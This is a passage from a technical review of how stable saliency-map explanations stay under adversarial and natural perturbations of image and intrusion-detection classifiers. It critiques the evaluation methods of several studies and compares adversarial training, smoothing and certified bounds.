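For the same model and attack, a paper would report 0.8 if it included only the inputs that survived the attack, and 0.5 if it included all inputs. The 0.8 is closer to a measure of explanation stability, but it covers only the 40 inputs that were hardest to attack. The 0.5 mixes changes in the explanation with changes in the prediction. Readers need both figures and the number of inputs used for each.

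Reporting only survivors can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second classifier keeps 90 labels under the same attack, including the 40 that the first one keeps. Its maps for those 40 have a mean similarity of 0.85, which is better than the first classifier's 0.80, and its maps for the other 50 average 0.60. Its survivors therefore average

(40 × 0.85 + 50 × 0.60) / 90 = 0.71

The second classifier looks less stable than the first because it kept the labels of 50 additional difficult inputs. Comparing the two models only on inputs whose labels both keep removes this problem. When one model is tested at several budgets, the comparison can likewise be limited to inputs whose labels it keeps at every budget.

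The explanation attack avoids most of the problem. A perturbation of zero never changes the class, so every input has at least one permitted perturbation and none has to be excluded.

### Sample size and uncertainty

For an accuracy of p measured on n inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If accuracy is 40% on 100 inputs, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 9.6 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs, it is plus or minus 3 points. Mean similarity usually needs fewer inputs. If similarity has a standard deviation of 0.14 across inputs, the interval for 100 inputs is plus or minus 0.027. To compare two explanation methods on the same inputs, the tester should calculate the difference in similarity for each input, then the interval for the mean difference.

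Several perturbations of one input don't count as several inputs, because their results tend to be similar. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* handles this well by averaging the results for each original record, then resampling the records 10,000 times to get an interval.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. They don't account for a weak attack, which biases the result however many inputs the tester uses, or for random variation between training runs. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated their comparison of tree models on data from connected devices with five random seeds, the difference in their stability index was 0.025 ± 0.082, too uncertain to rank the models.

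### Accuracy falls while overlap with the object stays level

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, perturbed 189 ImageNet pictures to change the labels assigned by EfficientNetV2B0, a standard pre-trained classifier, and then examined the explanations for its predictions. They used FGSM and ten steps of BIM. Both could change each pixel by at most 2.5% of the brightness range, or 6.4 out of 255.

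To judge the explanations, they needed to know where the object was in each picture, so they used Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. They kept only pictures with one object and a clean outline. They then measured how much the 15% of pixels with the highest importance scores overlapped with the object, dividing the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one.

| | Accuracy | Grad-CAM overlap | SmoothGrad overlap | LIME overlap |
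|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.94% | 34.66% | 19.83% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 19.63% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 19.46% | 24.63% |

Under BIM, the number of correct predictions fell from 170 to 86, while Grad-CAM's overlap with the object fell by less than two percentage points. Nur and Sadat suggest that their measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the attack, which is a better reading than that the explanations were much more robust than the labels.

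A map's overlap with an object can stay the same even when all of its highest-scoring pixels change. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a dog fills 30 of them. Before the attack, the 15 highest-scoring pixels are 10 on the dog's head and 5 in the grass. Afterwards, they are 10 on its legs and 5 in another patch of grass. The overlap with the dog is 10/35, or 0.29, both times, but the two sets of 15 pixels have none in common.

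Their other measure, root mean square error, has the same weakness because it also compares each map with the object. For two yes/no masks, it is the square root of the share of pixels where they differ. In the example, the masks differ on 25 of the 100 pixels both before and after the attack, so the error is 0.5 both times.

The map can also stay on the object when the label changes. If the network mistakes one bird species for another, the evidence for the wrong species is probably still on the bird. Nur and Sadat explained whatever class the network predicted after the attack, so under BIM more than half of their maps are for wrong predictions.

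The attacks were also probably too weak. An undefended ImageNet classifier should lose nearly all its accuracy at 4/255, but this one kept 45.5% at a larger budget. Steps that were too small, or a budget applied on the wrong input scale, could explain the gap. Sampling error can't, because with 189 images it is only about 7 percentage points either way. A stronger attack would presumably have reduced accuracy further and might also have changed the maps more.

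### Medical images with the labels held fixed

Repetto and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They attacked the explanations of four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin, retina and chest images, with a budget of 2/255 and the predicted class held fixed. They tested ten explanation methods in all, attacking 100 random images per method. Clean accuracy on these images ranged from 87% to 97%. The researchers didn't run a prediction attack, so they didn't measure how accurate the networks would be under one.

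The search minimised

(1/k) Σ I(x + δ)_i + λ × (loss for the original class)

where the sum covers the k pixels that scored highest in the original map. The first term lowers their scores, and the second discourages a change of label. With λ at only 0.0001, the second term is weak, so the algorithm also checked the class at each of its 100 steps. It kept the best image whose class had not changed.

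As written, the first term uses raw scores instead of the normalised ones that Ghorbani and colleagues used, so the search can improve that term just by scaling down every score in the map.

Repetto and colleagues compared the maps using SSIM, ℓ2 distance and a new measure, convolution density agreement. It works as follows:

1. Replace each score with the average over a 3 × 3 block of pixels.
2. Divide each map by its sum, so that its scores add up to 1.
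3. Compute 1 − JSD(P, Q), where P and Q are the two resulting maps.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions. It compares each map with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i/M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i/M_i)

The agreement is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap after the averaging in the first step. Because of this averaging, maps that differ by a small shift still partly agree. If a map's entire score sits on one pixel and moves to the next, the agreement is 0.67. It falls to 0.33 after a move of two pixels and to 0 after three or more. This tolerance is very small for a measure meant to compare regions of an image 224 pixels wide.

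The measure can also be high for unrelated maps. Two maps whose pixel scores are all drawn independently from the same exponential distribution have an agreement of about 0.72 before the averaging and 0.96 after it. Real maps are less uniform, so their chance level could be much lower. The tester can measure this level by comparing the maps of unrelated images.

The table gives the range of average results for five of the methods across the three datasets. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. LibraGrad changes how gradients flow back through a transformer, and here the researchers combined it with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM.

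| Explanation method | Networks | SSIM | Convolution density agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Convolutional | 0.27–0.45 | 0.44–0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.62–0.93 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Convolutional | 0.23–0.54 | 0.54–0.77 |
| AttnLRP | Transformers | 0.53–1.00 | 0.64–0.96 |
| LibraGrad | Transformers | 0.27–0.59 | 0.29–0.84 |

SmoothGrad is far more stable than the input gradient by SSIM for every network and dataset, but the input gradient does slightly better by agreement in four of the twelve cases. Repetto and colleagues take its higher agreement scores as a sign that the attack preserved the overall structure of the maps. That may be right, but it is hard to tell without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

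### Natural changes to the same images

Repetto and colleagues also reduced the contrast of the images, compressed them as JPEGs and added speckle, a grainy kind of noise. These changes aren't aimed at the explanation and don't hold the label fixed. The results for ResNet50 on skin images show how differently the methods respond:

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM SSIM | Grad-CAM++ SSIM | SmoothGrad SSIM |
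|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation attack, 2/255 | 0.91 (labels held) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The attack worked on Grad-CAM++. It changed the maps more than any of the natural changes did, although it moved no pixel value by more than two brightness steps.

Images whose labels changed must account for some of the fall in Grad-CAM's similarity under speckle, but probably not all of it. Accuracy under speckle was 18 percentage points lower than on clean images. If similarity had dropped to zero for 18% of the maps and stayed at 0.92 for the rest, the average would have been 0.75, but it was 0.68.

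Explanation stability also depends on the network. ConvNeXt's accuracy stayed at 93% when contrast was lowered, but its Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of only 0.60, compared with 0.92 for ResNet50. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in either case.

For transformers, AttnLRP was more stable than LibraGrad under attack on all three measures, but LibraGrad had higher agreement under all three natural changes.

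### High scores: stability or a failed attack?

SmoothGrad's SSIM on ResNet50 was suspiciously constant, at 0.61 or 0.62 for four very different changes to the images. Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same unperturbed image may also have an SSIM of about 0.62. If they do, the attack had almost no effect here, and 0.62 mainly measures SmoothGrad's own randomness. Computing each original map twice and comparing the two would show whether this is the case.

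The search itself is also suspect. Three of the four convolutional networks normally use ReLUs, for which the gradient of an input-gradient map is zero almost everywhere. Averaging several such maps, as SmoothGrad does, doesn't change this. Repetto and colleagues don't mention a softplus copy of the network when they describe the attack. If they differentiated the original ReLU networks, the first term of the objective couldn't guide the search for either input gradients or SmoothGrad.

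The results offer some support for this suspicion. ConvNeXt uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so the search should have worked on it. For the input gradient, ConvNeXt had the lowest agreement of the four networks on all three datasets, between 0.44 and 0.49. Its architecture could also be responsible. Running the same attack on copies of the other three networks that use softplus instead of ReLU would test this.

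AttnLRP had the highest scores on retina images, with an SSIM between 0.96 and 1.00. The attack had some effect, because similarity fell as the researchers raised the budget from 1/255 to 16/255. But the large dark areas in retina scans may have inflated the scores. An explanation that multiplies a gradient by the pixel value gives black pixels a score of zero, so two maps match perfectly in those areas even if they differ elsewhere.

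Results from other methods are consistent with this. For gradient × input on the convolutional networks, SSIM was 0.23–0.39 on skin images and 0.53–0.66 on retina images. For the input gradient, which doesn't multiply by the pixel value, it was 0.27–0.33 on skin images and 0.29–0.45 on retina images. Leaving out the dark areas, or comparing the maps of two unrelated retina scans, would show how much of the near-perfect score comes from the background.

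The attack should be compared with random noise of the same size, and natural changes can't replace that control. On skin images, the transformer ViT had an AttnLRP similarity of 0.95 under attack and 0.72 under speckle. This doesn't prove the attack failed, because the speckle wasn't limited to 2/255. If random noise within 2/255 also gave 0.95, the attack would have had no more effect on the explanations than noise.

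### Intrusion detection with random perturbations

For each of 100 records, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* generated ten candidate perturbations by slightly changing nine traffic statistics, such as packet size and rate, without optimising the changes. In the main test, the scale of the changes was 1% of each feature's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. The study accepted up to five candidates per record, provided the class stayed the same and the confidence changed by no more than 0.05.

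This procedure fills in only the random-noise column of the protocol. It does not steer the candidates towards a larger change in the explanation, and the confidence limit removes some of the more disruptive ones. All the accuracies are for clean data.

| Model | Clean accuracy (balanced test) | Top-5 overlap of SHAP explanations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 98.1% | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) |
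| Random forest | 98.4% | 0.89 (0.86–0.91) |
| XGBoost | 98.4% | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |

Overlap is the number of features shared by both top fives divided by the number that appear in either, so replacing one feature gives 4/6, or 0.67. XGBoost's 0.78 would result if about a third of the explanations kept all five features and the rest had one replaced. Its clean accuracy is as high as the random forest's, so comparing clean accuracy would not have revealed the difference in explanation stability. An attacker searching within the same limits could do at least this much damage to the explanations, since the attacker could use any of these perturbations.

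The decision tree's explanations were less stable for attacks, which an analyst most needs to understand, than for harmless traffic. The mean cosine similarity over records was 0.91 for attacks and 0.999 for harmless traffic. This difference is not visible in the overall figures, which were a mean of 0.95 over records and a median of 0.9998 over all accepted perturbations. The median suggests that almost nothing changed, but the mean was lower because some explanations changed a great deal.

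Top-5 overlap is a sensible measure for this kind of data. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that a security analyst can't investigate large sets of features at once.

### Intrusion detection with an optimised attack

*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) used an optimised attack, DeepFool, but it targeted the label. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the input, steps just past the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so the perturbation size varies between records.

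They took 100 records from each of three datasets and compared the ten most important features before and after the attack. The last column shows the share of labels that DeepFool changed across three types of neural network. The chance level is for two random sets of ten features.

| Dataset | Features | Top-10 overlap by chance | SHAP | LIME | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 84–86% |
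| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 80–99% |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 99–100% |

SHAP's overlap is higher on BoT-IoT than on N-BaIoT, but on BoT-IoT it is below the level expected from random selection, which its 95% interval (0.42–0.49) excludes. Something must have pushed the original features out of the top ten more often than chance would. This could happen if the software switched to explaining the new class and ranked features by signed score.

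Munilla and Khammas conclude that LIME's rankings are more stable than SHAP's. The comparison is fair only if both methods explained the same class. LIME's mean and interval are identical to three decimal places on Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT. That is very unlikely for such different datasets, so it may be a copying error.

The high overlap on Edge-IIoT is hard to interpret for another reason. According to the text, labels rarely flipped there, but the table lists attack success rates of 84% to 86%. If few labels flipped in the overlap test, the high overlap could just mean that the attack failed on most records.

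Another of their experiments shows why overlap isn't enough. They added a feature unrelated to the task before training, then attacked the model. LIME had the more stable rankings, but it placed this irrelevant feature at or near the top of its explanations. SHAP was more resistant, so its explanations were better by this test.

### What accounts for the differences between studies

None of these studies filled in all the columns of the protocol:

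| Study | Prediction attack | Explanation attack | Other perturbations | What the new map was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nur and Sadat | Yes | No | None | The object's outline |
| Repetto and colleagues | No | Yes | Natural changes | The original map |
| *Beyond Detection Accuracy* | No | No | Small untargeted changes | The original map |
| Munilla and Khammas | Yes | No | None | The original map |
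| Rajhans and Khawarev | Yes | No | None | The original map |

Nur and Sadat found that explanation scores stayed level, while Repetto and colleagues found large changes, although both studies tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. The perturbation budget can't explain the difference, since Nur and Sadat's was more than three times as large. The studies also differ in the attack's objective, the measure and the model, so comparing them can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

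Comparisons within a single study are more informative. The choice of measure alone can make a large difference. For the input gradient on ResNet50 and skin images, the same pairs of maps had an agreement of 0.75 and an SSIM of 0.29. The model also appears to matter. SmoothGrad's SSIM on skin images was 0.62 for ResNet50 and 0.84 for VGG16, though part of that gap could come from the attack working better on one network than the other.

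No study here isolates the effect of the attack's objective by running both attacks on one model at the same budget and comparing the maps with the same measure. For Nur and Sadat's experiment, the measure would be the easiest to check first. Their code and images are public, so another researcher could recompute the maps and compare each attacked map with its original.

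## What adversarial training and smoothing do to both measures

Adversarial training is the standard way to raise robust accuracy, and it usually makes gradient maps look cleaner. Published measurements disagree on whether it also makes them more stable. Smoothing only the explanation can make maps more stable, but it can't change robust accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

### The min–max objective

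Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where J is the classification loss and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is a prediction attack, usually PGD. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. In practice, the software attacks a batch of training images, updates the weights once, and moves on to the next batch. A 40-step attack adds 40 forward and backward passes to every update.

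This objective depends only on the classifier's scores within the budget, not on the explanation, and two classifiers can have similar scores there but very different gradients. For example, 10 + max(x₁, x₂) has a margin of about 11 near (1, 1), so its loss stays below 0.00002 under any small perturbation. Adversarial training would barely change this function, so its gradient would still switch between (1, 0) and (0, 1) where x₁ = x₂.

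Adversarial training could make the explanations of real networks either more or less stable. It lowers the slope of the score, which makes the direction of an explanation map easier to change if the curvature stays the same. But curvature also helps attacks on the prediction, so training may reduce it too, which would make the map's direction harder to change.

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can learn to resist the most harmful perturbation of an image but still be fooled by one in another direction. The paper links this weakness to unstable explanations. A single gradient step against the label, without the sign function, moves the image along its gradient map, so if the map's direction changes easily, an attacker has many directions to try.

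### Three ways of training the same networks

Bhusal and colleagues began with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth curve. Its gradient map is H′(w·x) w. Between x and x′, the slope H′ changes by at most sup|H″| times |w·(x′ − x)|, where sup|H″| is the sharpest bend anywhere on the curve. This gives the bound

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ sup|H″| × ‖w‖₂² × ‖x′ − x‖₂

For integrated gradients with baseline u, the right-hand side becomes

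(sup|H′| × ‖w‖₂ + ½ sup|H″| × ‖w‖₂² × ‖x − u‖₂) × ‖x′ − x‖₂

Suppose H is the logistic curve, w has length 2 and the perturbation has length 0.1. The gradient map can then change by at most 0.04, and integrated gradients with a baseline at distance 1 by at most 0.07.

The bound is a weak guide to deep networks, because a perturbation can't rearrange a one-layer model's map. For ReLU, sup|H″| is also infinite.

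The experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing block sits after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. This is meant to remove small-scale fluctuations that would make the gradient change abruptly.

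Sparsity is the Gini index of the absolute importance scores. It is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.35. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the percentage change in the importance map with the change in the raw class scores, and lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues averaged the explanation measures over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, so the networks were compared on the same images.

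| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity, gradient | Sparsity, integrated gradients | ROS, gradient | ROS, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
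| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

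On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and raised robust accuracy by at least 50 points. The smoothing block hardly changed either accuracy.

Two of the robust accuracies look odd. The stated CIFAR-10 budget is 0.1, or 25.5/255, and 54.3% at that size would be far better than any result on RobustBench, where the average model keeps 53.4% at 8/255. The budget may have been applied to standardised pixels, which would make it only about 6/255. On ImageNette, the adversarially trained network kept 12.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Its training attack had a budget of 1/255 but a step size of 2/255, so every step moved each pixel value to one end of its allowed range. The ImageNette rows are therefore weak evidence of how robustness affects explanations.

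The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the images, kept only noisy copies with the same predicted class, and compared the maps by SSIM. In this test, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing made them even more stable, especially on ImageNette.

### How large the trade-off is

Bhusal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable under noise but worsens relative output stability. Taken as plain numbers, the gradient maps' ROS rose by 19% on Fashion-MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNette. For integrated gradients, the increases were 27%, 5% and under 1%. (The values seem small for percentage changes combined over thousands of pixels. If they are natural logarithms, the gradient maps' increases are larger: a factor of eight on Fashion-MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10.)

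Smoothing, the claimed remedy for the trade-off, has a smaller effect than the trade-off itself. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the gradient maps' ROS from 2.55 to 2.54. When the researchers moved the smoothing block deeper into the network, ROS was 0.23 or 0.24 above the value for ordinary training, slightly worse than the 0.22 increase from adversarial training without smoothing.

They don't report how much results vary between training runs, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea. They replaced the Gaussian filter with a mean filter, which weights all nine positions equally. By their formula, the Gaussian filter for a 28-pixel image has a standard deviation of about 4.6 pixels, so within a 3 × 3 block its corner weights are 95% of the central one. The two filters are therefore nearly the same, and they are even more alike for larger images. Yet the gradient maps' ROS on ImageNette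 was 2.77 with one and 2.52 with the other, and this difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 attributed to adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing the filter made much less difference than adversarial training did, so the trade-off in gradient maps is more credible there.

A higher ROS after adversarial training may come from the measure itself. ROS divides each pixel's change by its original score, and sparse maps have many scores close to zero. If every score in a four-pixel map changes by 0.01, the combined relative change is 0.12 for original scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but 1.73 for 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Adversarial training also makes the raw class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator of ROS. Both effects raise ROS even if the map changes no more than before. Cosine similarity or top-k overlap on the same pairs of images would show whether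 the maps became less stable.

Both stability tests use random noise, so neither one measures what an explanation attack could do to these networks.

Faithfulness changed little overall. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the drop in the model's output, smoothing improved the result for gradient maps on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19 but worsened it for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28.

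Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated gradient maps for 20 images under each kind of training, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's. The students preferred cleaner maps, but they could not see whether a map was accurate or how it would change under attack. Their higher trust would be a drawback if an attacker could still change the map.

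### Why the maps become sparse

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the classifier's gradient. Training against the attack therefore works much like adding an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which tends to push some of its entries to zero. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42. If both classify equally well, ℓ∞ training penalises the second more, while ℓ2 training penalises them equally.

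Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary loss, ε times a term for the worst change in the score within the budget, and λ times a penalty on large weights. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while ε and λ shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach, among all classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, one that minimises

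(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α × (a measure of the size of the weights)

where α is the limit of λ/ε. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ℓ1, as in the linear case.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, and its objective equals ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses, but experiments suggest the result holds more widely. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs, and on ImageNet ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm and increased the share of entries near zero. This happened even at budgets small enough to leave clean accuracy about the same. Shrinking every entry equally could also push more of them below a fixed threshold, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale, increased too. Hoyer sparsity did not increase with ℓ2 adversarial training or a stronger weight penalty, so the effect seems specific to ℓ∞ attacks.

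A sparse map can still be unstable. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) where x₁ > x₂ and (0, 1) where x₂ > x₁, and both are as sparse as possible. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the constant gradient (0.5, 0.5). All three gradients have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so the penalty is the same for both functions, even though only the average has a stable map.

### Training for stable explanations

The direct approach is to add a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the maps of x and a perturbed x′. IG-NORM, from 2019, does this with integrated gradients. Tang and colleagues point out that such penalties are slow to minimize, because this requires differentiating a map that is already a derivative, and that they use the original map as the reference even when it is noisy.

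ATEX fine-tunes a trained network using only its predictions. For each image, it computes a SmoothGrad map, moves the image a short way along the map's direction, and then moves it at right angles to that direction. The network has to give the same prediction before and after the second move. If the score doesn't change when the image moves at right angles to the map, the gradient there can only point along the map, so its direction stays fixed.

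Tang and colleagues tested ATEX with real explanation attacks and compared it with an otherwise similar softplus network. On Fashion-MNIST, with an untargeted attack at a budget of 0.08, the overlap of the 50 most important pixels was 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 without it. Rank correlation was 0.69 and 0.54, respectively. The ATEX network's accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% for the ATEX network tuned to a budget of 0.02. The gains on handwritten digits were smaller, and in one of the six tests the overlap was lower with ATEX.

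Mehrpanah and colleagues found a method that takes less computation, which is to train with a larger learning rate. Training with large steps tends to leave sharp valleys in the loss and settle in flatter ones, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, so flatness with respect to the weights also limits curvature with respect to the input. Their proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that a ratio involving the network's activations and weights doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

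This method was compared with others on ImageNette by running an optimised explanation attack and recording sensitivity, where lower values mean more stable explanations. The score subtracts a penalty for changing the output.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | None |
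| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | None |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | One extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | One extra forward and backward pass |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | None |

Adversarial training cut the ResNet's sensitivity by about two thirds. This is better evidence about attacks than the ROS figures, because here a search tried to move the map, and scaling each map to unit length stops near-zero scores from dominating. It suggests that adversarial training can make gradient maps considerably more stable, though a larger learning rate did so more cheaply. ("Sharpness-aware minimisation" trains against harmful changes to the weights instead of the input.)

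The researchers measured accuracy only on clean images and ran no prediction attack, so the table can't show whether a larger learning rate also makes the predicted label more stable. The baseline is also weak. Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 96.3% on the same dataset, so part of the larger learning rate's advantage may come from comparing a well-tuned network with a poorly tuned one. Larger learning rates also made attention maps less stable by concentrating the attention weights.

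*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents EGAT, a method that combines adversarial training with two explanation losses. The first loss penalises differences between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its attacked version. The second pushes the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, so that nobody has to mark the important regions by hand. Another loss term uses blends of two images from the same class.

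At a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), EGAT's accuracy on the eight datasets ranged from 42% to 98%, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. Adversarial training accounts for most of the gain in robust accuracy. Removing the greyscale loss slightly raised mean robust accuracy across the datasets, from 56.5% to 58.1%. No experiment removed only the loss on map differences, so its contribution is unknown.

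There is less evidence on explanations. Chen and colleagues show stable heat maps for three images but report no stability score. The attack used in training also targets the label, so the first loss stabilizes the map only against perturbations of that kind. The greyscale target could lead to maps that simply copy the image, which would hardly change under a small perturbation but would reveal nothing about the classifier. On seven of the eight datasets, keeping only the highlighted region lowered the correct class's probability more for EGAT than for ordinary training, which suggests that the region left out useful evidence.

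Training reportedly takes 16% longer. If it used the same ten-step attack as testing, the method it was compared with must already have been slow, because the attack alone adds ten forward and backward passes per batch.

### Smoothing the explanation and leaving the classifier alone

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1 in place of each ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions, so clean and robust accuracy cannot change. Their curvature theorem implies that a smaller β lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn. The map takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

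For a single ReLU, the two methods are equivalent. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when w·x is positive and zero otherwise, so it is a step. SmoothGrad averages this step over random noise, which gives w times the probability that the noisy value is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, that probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−βz)), where z = w·x

which is exactly the slope of softplus. Logistic noise looks much like Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β. For deeper networks there is no such proof, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two kinds of map look similar.

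The effect is easy to see on the smoothed max(x₁, x₂), where the first feature's score is 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))).

| β | First feature's score at (1.00, 0.99) | First feature's score at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

With β = 1, the perturbation that swapped the original map changes the score by only 0.005, but with β = 1,000, it swaps the map as before.

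The stable map misrepresents the deployed model at (1.00, 0.99), where it gives the two features almost equal credit even though only x₁ affects the true score under tiny changes. It describes larger changes better, as the exact Shapley values do. A user needs the original gradient to see how the model responds to tiny changes, but may be better off with the smoothed gradient to see which features support the prediction.

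In a deep network, the smoothed copy's outputs can differ much more from the original's. The smoothed maximum at (1.00, 0.99) is 1.69 instead of 1.00, and errors like this can build up from layer to layer. After Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy was no better than chance, so maps from such a copy would be gradients of a network that can't classify. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that at small β, gradient maps resemble those of guided backpropagation, which barely depend on the network's weights.

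A tester should therefore check how often the copy predicts the same class as the original, then run a deletion test on the original network using the smoothed map. If removing the pixels that map highlights lowers the original's score as much as removing those the unsmoothed map highlights, smoothing hasn't reduced faithfulness by that measure.

### Certified limits on how far a map can move

Adversarial training and smoothing make attacks harder, but a stronger attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the map by more than a stated amount. Most certificates for explanations rely on averaging over noise. According to Anani and colleagues, Levine and colleagues gave the first one in 2019, which guarantees a minimum top-k overlap for a version of SmoothGrad.

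*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps. On CIFAR-10, each image went through 20 attacks, and the measured similarities stayed slightly above the guaranteed minimum. This bound is tightest for wide smoothing and small perturbations. Gradient maps can also be certified without random noise. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), Wicker and colleagues certify them against changes to the input or to the model's parameters.

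For the pixel-level certificates of Anani and colleagues, raising the required consistency across noisy copies from 75% to 90% nearly doubles the ℓ2 radius, from 0.10 to 0.19, but fewer pixels qualify. More noise also increases the radius but makes the map worse. Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image would require a radius of 12.2. At 75% consistency, that means adding noise with a standard deviation of 18 on a 0–1 brightness scale, which would destroy the image.

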